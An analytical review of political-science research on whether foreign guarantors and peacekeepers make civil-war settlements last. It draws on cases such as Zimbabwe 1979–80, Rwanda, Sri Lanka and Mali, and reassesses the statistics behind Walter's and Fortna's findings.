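Matanock and Lichtenheld found that missions that used conditional incentives were consistently associated with a lower risk of renewed conflict. The association remained when they controlled for observed differences between the cases, and it did not depend on whether the mission also had authority to use military coercion. They concluded that coercion was neither common nor necessary for peace.

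A threat that works never has to be carried out, so coercion may matter even though missions rarely use force. But Matanock and Lichtenheld also looked at whether missions had the authority to use force, and incentives were associated with longer peace where missions lacked it. This gives good reason to doubt that UN missions need coercive mandates. It is weaker evidence that peace can last without any coercive power in the background, because a UN mandate does not cover every threat that the parties face. British troops intervened in Sierra Leone in 2000 under their own command while a UN mission was already there, and neighbouring states or former patrons may make threats that appear in no UN document.

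Elections can give outsiders regular occasions to check and reward compliance. In *Electing Peace* (2017), Matanock studies treaty provisions that allow former rebels to compete as parties. She argues that such elections draw in foreign observers and donors, who can see whether the government lets the former rebels campaign and whether the rebels are giving up violence for politics. Because elections recur, outsiders have repeated opportunities to withhold aid or recognition.

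This view is contested. As Matanock acknowledges, many researchers have found that post-war elections do not generally make peace more likely or more durable, and some have found that peace is less stable when former combatants take part. Angola supports the pessimists, since UNITA went back to war after the 1992 election even though the UN had declared the vote generally free and fair. If Matanock is right, the important difference is whether outsiders can withhold something the loser wants badly enough to keep the peace. A movement with its own diamond income, as UNITA had, has less to fear from donors.

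In Mozambique, the UN had such an inducement. Fortna told Legatis that a fund officially meant to help RENAMO become a political party was in effect a cash payout, which gave its leaders a direct reason to keep the peace. She thinks the UN's neutrality made the money acceptable. In Bangladesh's Chittagong Hill Tracts, the government itself paid the rebels, which exposed their leaders to accusations of selling out.

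Money can also remove practical obstacles. Governments emerging from civil war may lack the funds to resettle fighters, train a new police force or rebuild a province, which makes it easier for groups that would lose from these reforms to resist them. *International Third Parties and the Implementation of Comprehensive Peace Agreements* (Karreth, Quinn and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of their agreements the parties carried out between 1989 and 2015. Implementation was higher in countries that took part in international organisations with strong economic leverage, such as the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and regional development banks, and in countries that had received more foreign aid beforehand. Karreth and colleagues argue that past aid makes the promise of future aid believable.

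Donors may give more to governments that they expect to cooperate. Karreth and colleagues tried to address this with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the variation in aid or membership that comes from some outside source. Their result depends on the assumption that this source affects implementation in no other way, which the data cannot fully test. They also measured implementation rather than the survival of peace, and a government can carry out most of an agreement while still leaving its former enemies exposed.

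### Soldiers, mandates and other personnel

Most missions combine these activities, which makes their effects hard to separate. According to Legatis, Fortna thinks peacekeepers work in four ways. They change the parties' incentives by making war less attractive and peace more rewarding. They ease the parties' fears about each other's intentions, and they stop accidents and misunderstandings from escalating. They also press both sides to honour the political terms of the settlement, so that neither feels shut out of power and decides it would do better by fighting.

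This last pathway does not fit the worked example well, because the danger there is an attack. A government can also exploit a transition by banning its rivals' meetings or rewriting the electoral rules. Foreign troops can do little about that, but civilian staff who supervise the police and the vote may be able to help.

In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), Fortna divided missions after civil wars into four types, following an earlier classification by Doyle and Sambanis. Her count begins in 1944 and covers wars that ended with or without a settlement.

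| Type of mission | Usual make-up | Wars that resumed |
|---|---|---|
| None | No peacekeepers | 31 of 74 (42%) |
| Observer | A small number of unarmed monitors | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Traditional | Lightly armed units that usually may use force only in self-defence | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Multidimensional | Armed units plus a large civilian staff for elections, police and human rights | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Enforcement | Larger, better-armed forces that can act without the parties' consent | 6 of 13 (46%) |

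These raw rates do not show which type of mission works best. Chance could easily produce differences this large (p = 0.81), and one more failure would have raised the rate for observer missions to 38 percent. Enforcement missions may also go to the most dangerous countries. Fortna's later research tried to account for such differences. Columbia Magazine reports that she found that well-armed missions and missions the parties had invited only to observe were both effective. In her interview with Legatis, she said one of her most surprising findings was that militarily stronger missions were not necessarily more effective. She said soldiers often need weapons to protect themselves, but much of their work is mediating, applying political pressure and keeping foreign attention and aid tied to the peace.

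Using detailed data on the number and type of UN personnel, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) found that civil war became less likely to recur as the UN deployed more military troops. Other types of personnel did not have the same effect. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at whether a UN mission was present, so they counted a dozen observers the same as a force of 15,000. In Hultman and colleagues' view, troops matter because they can defend the peace and so ease the commitment problem.

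These findings are less contradictory than they look, because the studies measured different things. Hultman and colleagues counted soldiers, while Matanock and Lichtenheld recorded what a mission could do and what it made conditional. A large force without the authority to impose peace can still guard weapons, patrol between camps and make a surprise attack harder, all with both sides' consent. The 6,000 UN troops in Mozambique did much of their work this way.

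Part of the apparent effect of troops could come from incentives. The UN Security Council probably sends more soldiers where its members care more about the outcome, and those members may also give the same countries more aid and diplomatic attention. Part of the apparent effect of incentives could likewise come from troops, since missions that offer generous incentives may have more soldiers. Separating the two effects would require comparing missions of similar size with and without conditional incentives, and there may be too few missions to do this well.

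The weak result for other personnel should also be treated with some caution. Missions usually have far fewer observers than soldiers, so the data contain little information about what several thousand observers would achieve. The twentieth observer in a country may also add little even if the first ten were essential. Hultman and colleagues give planners good reason to ask for more troops, but their finding does not show that a mission could do without observers.

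### Zimbabwe, 1979–80

Zimbabwe is a useful test of these ideas because a small force with limited powers oversaw a transition that both sides had good reason to fear. White people made up less than 5 percent of the population of Rhodesia, as the country was then called. Ian Smith's white-minority government had declared independence from Britain in 1965. Robert Mugabe's ZANU and Joshua Nkomo's ZAPU fought it from bases in neighbouring countries and later formed an uneasy alliance, the Patriotic Front. By mid-1979 about 2,000 people were dying each month, according to an Australian government history, Anzac Portal's *Australian peacekeepers in Southern Rhodesia with CMF 1979 to 1980*.

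For years, both leaders had treated control of the armed forces as the central question. Walter quotes Smith saying in October 1976 that any agreement depended on white control of the army and police during the transition. If the African side went back on the agreement, he said, there would be no interim government any time soon, which sounds as much like a bargaining threat as a fear. Two months later, Mugabe called it ridiculous to entrust his people's security to settlers who were killing them. In May 1977 he said he would rather Smith held every seat in parliament and the Patriotic Front controlled the army than the reverse.

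The talks at Lancaster House in London began in September 1979. By mid-October the Patriotic Front had accepted a parliament of 100 members with 20 seats reserved for whites, but agreement on a ceasefire took until December. The final terms gave each side some protection. The guerrillas had escape routes across the border, while white Rhodesians kept control of the air force and could hold dual citizenship with Britain, which gave them a country to move to if the new government mistreated them.

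Britain first planned a monitoring force of about 300. The final force numbered roughly 1,500: about 1,200 British personnel, 152 Australians, 76 New Zealanders, 46 Kenyans and 24 Fijians. Walter's figure of 1,200 for the whole Commonwealth force matches the British contingent alone. British troops took on the most dangerous roles.

The ceasefire began at midnight on 28 December 1979. Some monitors went to the bases of the Rhodesian Security Forces and others to the guerrillas' assembly points. Hansard (1980), the record of British parliamentary debates, reports 14 assembly points and some 22,000 Patriotic Front personnel. There were about 15 guerrillas for every member of the monitoring force, even counting the monitors at the Rhodesian bases. The Australians were in charge of four of the assembly points, according to Virtual War Memorial Australia's *Commonwealth Monitoring Force*. The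 Government of Canada's *Operation Oxide* adds that the monitors counted the guerrillas as they assembled, and that a separate Commonwealth group from eleven countries observed the election.

The monitors could not have stopped a determined attack by either side, and Australian politicians stressed that the monitors would observe the peace but not enforce it. The British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, had also agreed that they would watch the government's forces only at their bases, so the special forces largely escaped scrutiny. By some accounts, Rhodesian special forces planned to kill Mugabe and other ZANU leaders and called off the operation three hours before it was due to start. It is unclear whether the presence of British soldiers influenced that decision.

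In a later interview that Walter quotes, Mugabe called their presence in the camps "really vital" because it prevented the Rhodesian forces and their South African allies from attacking the assembly points. He had no obvious reason to flatter the British after he had won, so the remark deserves some weight. It fits the idea of a trip wire, since the Rhodesians could hardly have bombed the camps without killing British troops. But it shows only what one side believed about the other's calculations. The Official History of Australian Peacekeeping, which Anzac Portal quotes, however, calls the plan "an insane and irresponsible gamble".

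Both sides broke the ceasefire many times and intimidated voters. According to Anzac Portal's *Operation Agila*, the monitors were thinly spread and would have been vulnerable if the transition had failed. Even so, the election took place from 27 to 29 February 1980 without a major incident. Mugabe's party won 63 percent of the vote and 57 of the 80 seats not reserved for whites.

The force left too early to guarantee the whole transition. It pulled back to a camp at an airport near the capital on 2 March, and most of the Australians flew home on 5 March, six weeks before the country became independent. Mugabe had wanted them to stay while the two guerrilla armies and the Rhodesian forces merged, but only five remained, for ten days. A British training team later helped to build the new army. The monitors protected the guerrillas while they were gathered in the camps, but left before the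 three armies merged, the stage when much of the danger arises according to Walter's theory.

The old enemies did not go back to war. One likely reason is that the side with the most to fear before the election won it, while the whites still had experienced officers, an air force and British passports. The worst violence after independence came from a split within the winning alliance. ZANU and ZAPU fighters clashed within a year, and from 1983 Mugabe's army killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where ZAPU had most of its support.

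## When the guarantor's own promise is in doubt

A guarantor makes its promise while both sides still have their armies, but may have to keep it after they have disarmed. By then it may have less reason to act. Its voters may object to casualties, a new government may have other priorities, and a side that has disarmed can no longer threaten to leave the treaty. The guarantee has moved the commitment problem from the warring sides to the guarantor. *Credible commitment problems in civil war* (2020), a post on the defence studies blog Defence in Depth, argues that academics and policymakers neglect the credibility of guarantors and peacekeepers.

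In the worked example, the government gains 30 by attacking disarmed rebels, so it keeps an equal split only if gL is at least 30. The probability of punishment, g, depends on whether the guarantor would choose to intervene. Suppose the guarantor gains V if the settlement survives and loses C by intervening, so that it acts only if V is greater than C. Its army can inflict a loss, L, of 100, and the government thinks C is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If V is 20, the guarantor acts with probability 0.2 and gL is 20, which protects the 65–35 split but not the equal one. If the government can double the guarantor's possible losses, perhaps by threatening to kill its soldiers, C ranges from 0 to 200, g falls to 0.1 and no treaty is safe. V would then have to be at least 60 to protect an equal split.

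### Interest, force and a visible signal

In her 1997 article, Walter sets three conditions for a credible guarantee. The guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise, such as an old colonial tie, an investment, an alliance or a strategic concern. It must be willing to use force and strong enough to punish whichever side breaks the treaty. It should also be able to signal its resolve, either with a garrison large enough to deter an attack or with a trip wire. In the example, interest corresponds to V and military strength to L. A signal helps the parties judge V, which they cannot observe directly.

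Syria met all three conditions in Lebanon in 1976. It had a strong interest in its neighbour, an army that no Lebanese militia could match, and thousands of soldiers in the country. But it had intervened to protect its own position. It entered the war on the side of Christian militias, yet by 1978 it was shelling Christian districts of Beirut. Its troops stayed until 2005. A guarantor can have a strong interest in a country without caring whether a particular treaty survives, and only an interest in the treaty adds to V.

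The condition about force is harder to judge, because guarantees backed by little force sometimes succeed. Ethiopia sent no troops to Sudan in 1972, when Emperor Haile Selassie personally promised southern rebels that they would be safe if they returned. Walter calls this the weakest guarantee in her study. Ethiopian soldiers deposed the emperor in 1974, yet the peace lasted until 1983. Perhaps the promise mattered only in the first months, or perhaps the peace lasted mainly because the south had its own regional government and a share of the army.

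Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, separates the promise of a guarantee from its delivery. Dwyer classes the 1998 promise in Guinea-Bissau by ECOWAS, West Africa's regional organisation, as an enforcement guarantee, but ECOWAS sent only about 600 soldiers. They did not stop the rebel junta from overthrowing the president in May 1999. Dwyer finds that a guarantor's capacity affects the type of guarantee it is likely to give, but in Guinea-Bissau ECOWAS promised much more than it had the capacity to deliver.

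Some promises never lead to a deployment. Pakistan brokered Afghanistan's Islamabad Accord in the 1990s with Saudi and Iranian support. The accord provided for a commission with members from the Organisation of the Islamic Conference to monitor the ceasefire, but the commission was never formed and the war continued. *External intervention in civil wars*, a thesis from King's College London, concludes that promising a guarantee is less effective than deploying forces with a mandate to intervene. The condition about signals would predict this. However, deployed troops also make an attack harder, so the comparison does not show how much of their effect comes from the signal.

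A reputation for keeping promises might also make a guarantor believable. Isak Svensson's doctoral dissertation, *Elusive Peacemakers*, compared the guarantees that warring parties requested with those that outsiders promised. He found that the United Nations made fewer promises than other guarantors, but that peacekeepers were more likely to arrive when the UN was one of the guarantors. This may be because the UN promises peacekeepers where it expects few difficulties. The reason hardly matters to a rebel leader deciding whether to sign, who needs to know only whether the troops will come.

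Walter cannot test her conditions with her data, because by her count all six guaranteed settlements succeeded. She classes the wars in Vietnam and Laos as having no guarantee, since the United States did not intend to stay. Her reading of both cases is reasonable, but a researcher who counts only credible promises as guarantees will tend to find that guarantees work. The warring parties have to judge credibility before they know the outcome.

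### Guarantors that take sides

An outsider with a strong interest in a civil war usually favours one side. Suppose that the government and the rebels could each gain 30 by breaking a treaty, and that a guarantor could inflict a loss of 100 on either. A neutral guarantor with little at stake would punish a breach by either side with probability 0.2, which deters neither. The rebels' foreign patron would punish the government with probability 0.6 but the rebels with probability 0.05. The patron deters the government but not the rebels, so the government has good reason not to sign.

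A patron can still help if it uses its influence to restrain its own side. *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* describes how Kenya and Malawi brought their ally RENAMO to the talks on Mozambique. South Africa had backed RENAMO under apartheid, and in 1994 its new president, Nelson Mandela, persuaded the movement to take part in the election. A neutral mediator would have had less influence over RENAMO because it would have had less to withhold.

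The direction of a mediator's bias may also matter. Svensson (2007), in *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers*, examined mediation in all armed conflicts within states between 1989 and 2003. Mediators who favoured the government made a negotiated settlement more likely, while those who favoured the rebels had no significant effect. Svensson argues that a settlement requires the government to give up authority, while the rebels gain legitimacy, time and access to official institutions. A mediator on the government's side can reassure it that the rebels won't later exploit these gains.

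This argument and the worked example, in which the disarmed rebels are the ones who need protection, seem to conflict but concern different stages. Svensson measured whether the parties reached a settlement, and a mediator who persuades a government to sign may be a poor protector for the rebels once they have disarmed. Some mediators also never become guarantors. His finding therefore supports using a partisan mediator more than it supports using a partisan army to protect disarmed rebels.

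In her master's paper, *Third Party Intervention in Peace Agreements*, Sylvester (2019) takes the opposite view of bias. She concludes that non-military intervention by a single state, including mediation, tends to fail, mostly because the mediator cannot be impartial, and that letting one side win would be better. But almost any state that intervenes alone has a favourite, so partiality is easy to find after an agreement has collapsed. Partiality explains failure only if successful mediators were less partial, and Svensson's results suggest that they often weren't.

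*State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* offers a way to reconcile these views, because it links lasting peace to satisfied backers, whichever side they had supported. For example, the 1998 agreement in southern Chad left a president friendly to France in office, which gave France a selfish reason to support the treaty, and France expanded its trade with Chad.

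Of the 98 agreements in the study, 58 failed. This 59 percent failure rate is well above the 37 percent found by Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild, partly because this study includes partial agreements and treats an agreement as over when a new one replaces it. The study measures economic disagreement between backers by how much their trade with the country differs. This is a rough measure, because the United States usually trades more with a country than a poor neighbour does, even if both are equally happy with the peace.

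Russia's role in Abkhazia, which Svensson includes in a later book on biased mediators, shows how a partisan guarantee can harm the other side. From 1994, Russian peacekeepers patrolled the ceasefire line between Georgia and the breakaway region. The ceasefire mostly held for 14 years, and Russia had strong reasons to stay. But after its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised Abkhazia as an independent state. The Abkhaz had gained lasting protection, but Georgia had lost any prospect of recovering the territory by agreement.

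### Vietnam and Laos: leaving on a known date

The Paris agreement of January 1973 gave the United States 60 days to withdraw its remaining troops from South Vietnam but left roughly 150,000 North Vietnamese soldiers there. President Richard Nixon had privately assured South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that America would respond with full force if the North broke the agreement. Congress had not approved this promise, and in mid-1973 it banned American combat operations in Indochina from 15 August.

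Nixon resigned a year later. When North Vietnamese forces captured the province of Phuoc Long in January 1975, the United States did not respond militarily, and Hanoi could be fairly confident that American forces would not return. Saigon fell on 30 April. L was very large because the United States had far more military power than it needed, but by then g was close to zero.

In Laos, the government and the communist Pathet Lao signed a ceasefire in February 1973. American forces left, while North Vietnamese troops stayed. Walter writes that fighting resumed shortly afterwards in both Laos and Vietnam, and that a foreign presence with a declared end date did not help the negotiations. This description fits Vietnam better than Laos, where a coalition government took office in April 1974 and the Pathet Lao completed its takeover only in December 1975, after the communist victories in Cambodia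 and South Vietnam.

A known departure date can ruin a guarantee even if the guarantor keeps its word until then. If the rebels disarm in month six and the guarantor leaves in month twelve, a government that wants to attack only has to wait six months. The rebels can foresee this, so they will hide weapons or refuse to disarm. A departure date is safe only if something else, such as an army drawn from both sides, has made an attack unattractive by then.

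Vietnam is an imperfect test of the theory about disarmament, because both Vietnamese armies remained intact and the fighting never fully stopped. The United States had also been a combatant, so its departure deprived South Vietnam of an ally and caused the kind of shift in the balance of power that is associated with war in Powell's model.

### Rwanda: a small force that shrank

At the start of her 2002 book, Walter asks why negotiations brought peace to Bosnia but genocide to Rwanda. Rwanda's Hutu-led government and the mainly Tutsi rebels of the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF) signed the Arusha Accords in August 1993. They agreed to share cabinet posts and form a joint army, with 60 percent of soldiers from the government and 40 percent from the RPF. An international force was to oversee the transition.

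The accords allowed 37 days for setting up a transitional government, but the UN Security Council took 62 days just to create the force. It voted on 5 October, two days after the start of a battle in Somalia that killed 18 American soldiers and made the US government wary of new peacekeeping missions. The Council authorised about 2,500 troops, roughly half the number their commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, had wanted. His mandate gave him little freedom to use force.

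In January 1994 Dallaire told UN headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and lists of Tutsi in the capital, Kigali. The informant also said that extremists planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the best equipped in the force. Dallaire proposed to seize the weapons, but headquarters refused permission.

On 6 April, unidentified attackers shot down the president's plane. The next day, Rwandan soldiers killed the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers sent to protect her, and the genocide began. Belgium withdrew its troops, and on 21 April the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. In May it authorised 5,500 soldiers, but most arrived only after the RPF had won the war in July. By then the killers had murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi.

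Rwanda's extremists correctly expected that killing a few soldiers would drive the guarantor out, whereas a trip wire is meant to draw the guarantor further in. Belgium had once ruled Rwanda, and Walter treats such colonial ties as a sign of interest, but Belgium still withdrew its soldiers. In terms of the worked example, the attackers raised C above V by killing ten soldiers.

The broken promise also harmed people who had relied on it. About 2,000 people took shelter with Belgian UN troops at a technical school in Kigali. When the troops left on 11 April, soldiers and militiamen killed most of the people there. If the UN troops had never been at the school, some of them might have tried to hide elsewhere or flee.

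Dallaire later argued that about 5,000 well-equipped soldiers could have prevented much of the killing. Sceptics reply that the genocide moved too fast for reinforcements to arrive in time, but that objection does not apply to troops deployed before April. Even a larger force would have needed permission to act. The extremists also opposed the accords themselves, so reassuring them about their safety would probably not have been enough.

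### Sri Lanka: the guarantor goes to war

India's intervention in Sri Lanka met Walter's conditions better than most. About 55 million Tamils lived in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, across a narrow strait from Sri Lanka, where Tamil separatists had been fighting the Sinhalese-led government. According to Scudieri (1994), in *The Indian Peace-Keeping Force in Sri Lanka, 1987-90*, India also wanted to keep Western military influence off the island and feared that a separate Tamil state would encourage separatists in India.

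On 29 July 1987 the Indian and Sri Lankan governments signed an accord that promised more power for Tamil areas and required the guerrillas to surrender their arms. In the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, India agrees to "underwrite and guarantee the resolutions". The first Indian troops landed on 30 July. But according to Amnesty International's *Sri Lanka* (1990), the Tamil militant groups had not signed. The strongest of them was the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), whose leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, had publicly rejected the plan.

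India had helped to create the guerrilla forces that its peacekeepers now had to disarm. From August 1983 its foreign intelligence agency had trained and equipped up to 20,000 Tamil guerrillas, and Scudieri writes that this covert support continued throughout the peacekeeping mission.

The peacekeepers had a vague mandate and no plan for meeting resistance. Sri Lanka's president at first believed he commanded them. Prabhakaran agreed to a ceremonial surrender of weapons, but the LTTE handed over its worst equipment and buried the rest. Neither government knew how many weapons were in circulation, so India could not tell how much was missing. In September, fighting between Tamil groups and tension with Sinhalese residents forced the troops to take on police work as well.

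The arrangement collapsed in October. Fifteen captured LTTE members killed themselves with cyanide as the Sri Lankan authorities prepared to take them to the capital. The LTTE then repudiated the accord and attacked Sinhalese civilians in the east, killing some 200. It also captured and killed five Indian commandos. The Indian and Sri Lankan governments decided that India should disarm the LTTE by force.

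Indian planners allowed four days for the capture of Jaffna, the LTTE's stronghold. It took fifteen, and 319 Indian soldiers died. Many LTTE fighters escaped into the jungle, where they fought on for more than two years. India's force grew from one division to four. Amnesty International puts its peak at about 70,000 troops, and reports that 1,200 of them died. An estimated 10,000 civilians died in the north-east over the same period. Amnesty also documented 43 people who disappeared after witnesses saw Indian soldiers arrest them.

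India did carry out part of the political plan. The north-east elected a provincial council, and a Tamil group that had sided with India won most of the seats. But a new Sri Lankan president wanted Indian troops gone. The South Asia Terrorism Portal's *Cease fire framework before the Thimphu talks* reproduces a 1989 statement that their withdrawal would resume on 29 July. The last troops left in March 1990. Most members of the provincial administration fled, according to a press report cited by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada. The LTTE took control of the area, and by June it was at war with the government again.

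India's interest, force and visible resolve were not enough to sustain the accord it guaranteed, because the main rebel army had never accepted it. Sri Lanka is therefore better evidence of what happens when a guarantor tries to force a party to accept a settlement than of whether a guarantor can hold together a settlement that both sides want. Sylvester uses the accord as her case study of single-state intervention, but bias alone does not explain its failure. India had armed the Tamils and then fought the strongest Tamil group, while trying throughout to keep Sri Lanka united and win the Tamils more autonomy.

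### Mali and the shrinking supply of peacekeepers

Sri Lanka's government could ask India to leave, and a UN mission similarly depends on its host's consent. A party to the treaty can therefore dismiss the guarantor. In the worked example, a government that wanted to attack the rebels could set the guarantor's departure date instead of waiting for it.

In 2015 Mali's government signed an accord with northern rebels, many of them Tuareg, that promised regional autonomy and places in the army for former fighters. A UN mission supported the accord and monitored the ceasefire. In June 2023 Mali's military rulers, who had seized power in 2020 and turned to Russian mercenaries for help, demanded that the mission leave. The Security Council ended its mandate on 30 June and gave its some 13,000 soldiers and police six months to go.

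By August the army and the rebels were fighting around a base that the UN was vacating. The army and its Russian allies captured Kidal, the rebels' main town, in November, and the government formally ended the accord in January 2024. Although the accord collapsed as its guarantor left, the departure may have made the war easier without being its original cause. The rebels had already suspended their participation in the accord in December 2022, and the rulers may have expelled the mission because they had decided to retake the north.

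Elsewhere, money is the more immediate constraint. Dwyer counts 72,778 soldiers and police in UN missions in 2006 and 104,503 in 2016, and puts the annual budget for 2015–16 at $8.27 billion. Wagner's *Conflict Resolution in the Age of Disengagement* (University of California Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, 2026) reports that personnel have since fallen by 40 percent. The United States and China together owe about half of the peacekeeping budget and increasingly fail to pay on time or in full. At the end of 2025 the UN announced that it would cut its troops and police by another 25 percent. Applied to the 2016 figure, the two reductions would leave about 47,000 soldiers and police.

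Wagner attributes the decline partly to budgets, but she also argues that major powers now put sovereignty and strategic competition ahead of promoting democracy abroad, and that their withdrawal signals less confidence in international institutions. She does not expect general chaos, because many civil wars end informally when the balance of power discourages both sides from fighting. But such endings often leave the rebels armed and in control of territory. They avoid the dangerous step that guarantees are meant to make safe, so they offer little help to parties that want to merge their armies.

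The cuts also make the remaining promises less credible. A guarantor short of money can still sign a treaty, but the parties have less reason to believe its troops will arrive or stay. Missions that lose a quarter of their soldiers may have to give up bases in remote areas, where disarmed groups are most exposed.

The effects of a mission's departure are hard to measure. Sierra Leone did not return to civil war after a large UN force left in 2005, nor did Liberia after one left in 2018. But in Sudan's Darfur region, an attack on the city of El Geneina killed more than 100 people in January 2021, about two weeks after the joint UN and African Union mission's mandate ended. These outcomes reflect why the missions left as well as the loss of protection. The UN left Liberia after years of relative calm, while Mali's rulers expelled a mission that was obstructing them.

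Walter herself argues that a settlement can outlast the guarantor only if the parties have built a stable balance of their own, through constitutional protections and a well-balanced army. If so, the guarantor's departure is dangerous mainly where the parties have not yet carried out these terms. The present cuts could help test this, because they stem from a lack of money at headquarters rather than from progress or failure in a particular country. The test will be less reliable if the UN protects its most fragile missions and takes more soldiers from the safer ones.

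## How much longer guaranteed settlements last

Estimates of how much a guarantee lengthens peace range from almost complete protection to no detectable difference. Researchers disagree partly because they studied different wars and counted different things as guarantees. Some left out promises that the guarantor broke, while others counted every peacekeeping mission, including those in the country when the war resumed. Outsiders also choose where to give guarantees, so none of these comparisons shows by itself that a guarantee caused the longer peace.

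### Walter's six guaranteed settlements

In her 1997 article, Walter counts both explicit and implicit promises of protection as guarantees and grades them by strength. A weak guarantee requires no troops, but the guarantor's leader or a direct envoy must make the promise publicly during the negotiations, so that breaking it would damage the leader's reputation. A moderate guarantee requires at least 500 soldiers in the country before implementation begins, and a strong one at least 10,000. Ethiopia's guarantee in Sudan was weak, those in the Dominican Republic, Zimbabwe and Nicaragua were moderate, and the two in Lebanon were strong.

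By her count, all six wars with a guarantee ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years. Only two of the other 35 wars did, Colombia's in 1958 and Yemen's in 1970. The gap between 100 and 6 percent exaggerates what a guarantee adds, because in 24 of those 35 wars the parties never held serious talks, so there was no treaty to guarantee.

Among the 17 wars with negotiations, all 6 guaranteed cases succeeded, as did 2 of the 11 others. Walter reports a correlation of 0.783 between guarantees and success, which matches these counts. In two of the 11, Nigeria and Nicaragua in 1978–79, the talks produced no treaty. Excluding these two wars leaves 15 with a signed treaty, of which 6 out of 6 succeeded with a guarantee and 2 out of 9 without one. This second comparison is more relevant to a rebel leader deciding whether to sign.

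The table shows how much the result depends on a few coding decisions. Each row from the fourth onwards keeps the changes made in the rows above it. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large in the same direction if guarantees made no difference. It is calculated with Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for very small samples.

| Wars and coding | Lasted, with guarantee | Lasted, without | Chance of such a gap |
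|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 wars | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | under 0.1% |
| The 17 with negotiations | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 0.2% |
| The 15 with a signed treaty | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 0.6% |
| Lebanon 1976 counts as a failure | 5 of 6 (83%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 3% |
| Chad 1979 counts as guaranteed | 5 of 7 (71%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 10% |
| Vietnam and Laos 1973 count as guaranteed | 5 of 9 (56%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 38% |

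The case for recoding Lebanon is strong, since heavy fighting had resumed there by 1978. The case for recoding Chad is less clear. Its warring factions signed an accord in August 1979 under which Guinea, Benin and Congo were to send a neutral force to enforce the ceasefire, but the force did not arrive on schedule. A government of national unity took office in November and broke down by March 1980, and the war went on for another seven years. Walter treats Chad as evidence that enforcement matters, but codes it as a war without a guarantee.

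Vietnam and Laos are the most doubtful additions. Nixon made his promise to South Vietnam privately, so it would not meet even her standard for a weak guarantee, and the Paris agreement itself required American troops to leave. The bottom row is therefore a harsh test, but it still shows that the near-perfect record depends on how one counts guarantees that were never delivered or did not last.

Medical researchers face the same choice when patients stop taking a drug. Counting only those who finished the course shows how well the drug works when people take it, while counting everyone who received a prescription shows what a doctor can expect from prescribing it. Walter's coding is closer to the first approach, but negotiating parties need the second because they have only a promise when they sign.

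Another problem is that she counts a massive foreign army as a strong guarantee if it "brought peace to an otherwise war-torn state", though she acknowledges that such an army blurs the line between a settlement the parties reached and one outsiders imposed. A large intervention that failed to bring peace might therefore not be counted as a guarantee. This directly affects only the two Lebanese cases, but they are a third of her guaranteed settlements.

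The small number of cases also limited Walter's statistics. She tried a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of success while holding the others constant. Because no guaranteed settlement had failed, the regression could not give a finite estimate of the effect of guarantees, and she left the details out of the article. Her simpler correlations are still useful for ranking the features. In the 17 wars with negotiations, success had a correlation of 0.783 with guarantees and 0.491 with a military stalemate. The correlations for mediation and for the war's length and death toll were all close to zero.

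The 1997 article concludes that only peacekeeping backed by a promise to use force helps end wars, and that unarmed observers will do little good. Six cases cannot support such a firm distinction, especially since Sudan's guarantee involved no troops and the UN personnel in Nicaragua were unarmed. The same author's 2002 book, which extends the period to 1992, refers more broadly to a third party that enforces or verifies the transition.

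### Thirty-eight settlements and a ratio of 0.02

Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild (2001) measured how long their 38 settlements lasted instead of applying a five-year test. They estimated a hazard ratio of 0.02 for settlements with a third-party enforcer, meaning the risk of breakdown was 98 percent lower than in otherwise similar settlements without one. The ratio was 0.04 for settlements that gave a threatened group territorial autonomy.

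Only 14 of the settlements failed within five years, too few to estimate a ratio this small precisely. Suppose researchers observe guaranteed and unguaranteed settlements for the same total number of years. If one of the 14 failures is in the guaranteed group and 13 are in the other, the raw ratio is 1/13, or about 0.08. With two failures in the guaranteed group and 12 in the other, it is 0.17, so a historian's decision about a single case can double the estimate. With three and 11, it is 0.27.

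If both groups of settlements were observed for the same total time, the smallest ratio above zero that 14 failures could give is about 0.08, with one failure among the guaranteed settlements and 13 among the others. A ratio of 0.02 is possible if the guaranteed settlements were observed for almost four times as many years in total, which could happen because settlements that fail early add few years. The ratio could also come from the adjustment for other variables, which is the weakest part of the model.

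The model has seven variables and only two failures for each, while a common rule of thumb is about ten. With so few failures, some combination of the seven variables may separate nearly all the failed settlements from the survivors, even if several of the variables have little to do with peace. The estimates then move towards zero or infinity, much as they did in Walter's regression. Two of this model's ratios, 0.02 and 0.04, are extreme enough to suggest that something like this may have happened.

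The direction of the result is more believable than its size. But the result is only partly independent of Walter's finding, because both studies cover the settlements of 1945 to 1990. If a few lucky successes in those years made guarantees look more effective than they are, both studies would contain the same error.

### Peacekeepers after wars of every kind

The 115 cases in Fortna's 2004 article include periods of peace that followed victories and informal truces as well as settlements. She counted missions whether or not they could or would protect anyone, so the collapses of peace in Angola in 1992 and Rwanda in 1994 count against peacekeeping. Walter's cases include no such failures. This difference alone would make Fortna's estimates less favourable than Walter's.

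War resumed in 39 percent of her cases with peacekeepers and 42 percent of those without. But peacekeepers seldom arrive after an outright victory, and peace after a victory tends to last. In the post-Cold War cases without a clear winner, war resumed in 8 of the 16 without UN peacekeepers (50 percent) and 8 of the 23 with them (35 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance.

Fortna compared more similar cases by controlling for ten other features, including the outcome of the war, its death toll, the country's level of development and the size of its army. She used a Cox model, which estimates hazard ratios without assuming that the hazard rises, falls or stays level over time. For 1947 to 1999, the hazard ratio for peacekeeping was 0.68, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the years after the Cold War, the ratio was 0.32, a reduction in risk of about two-thirds.

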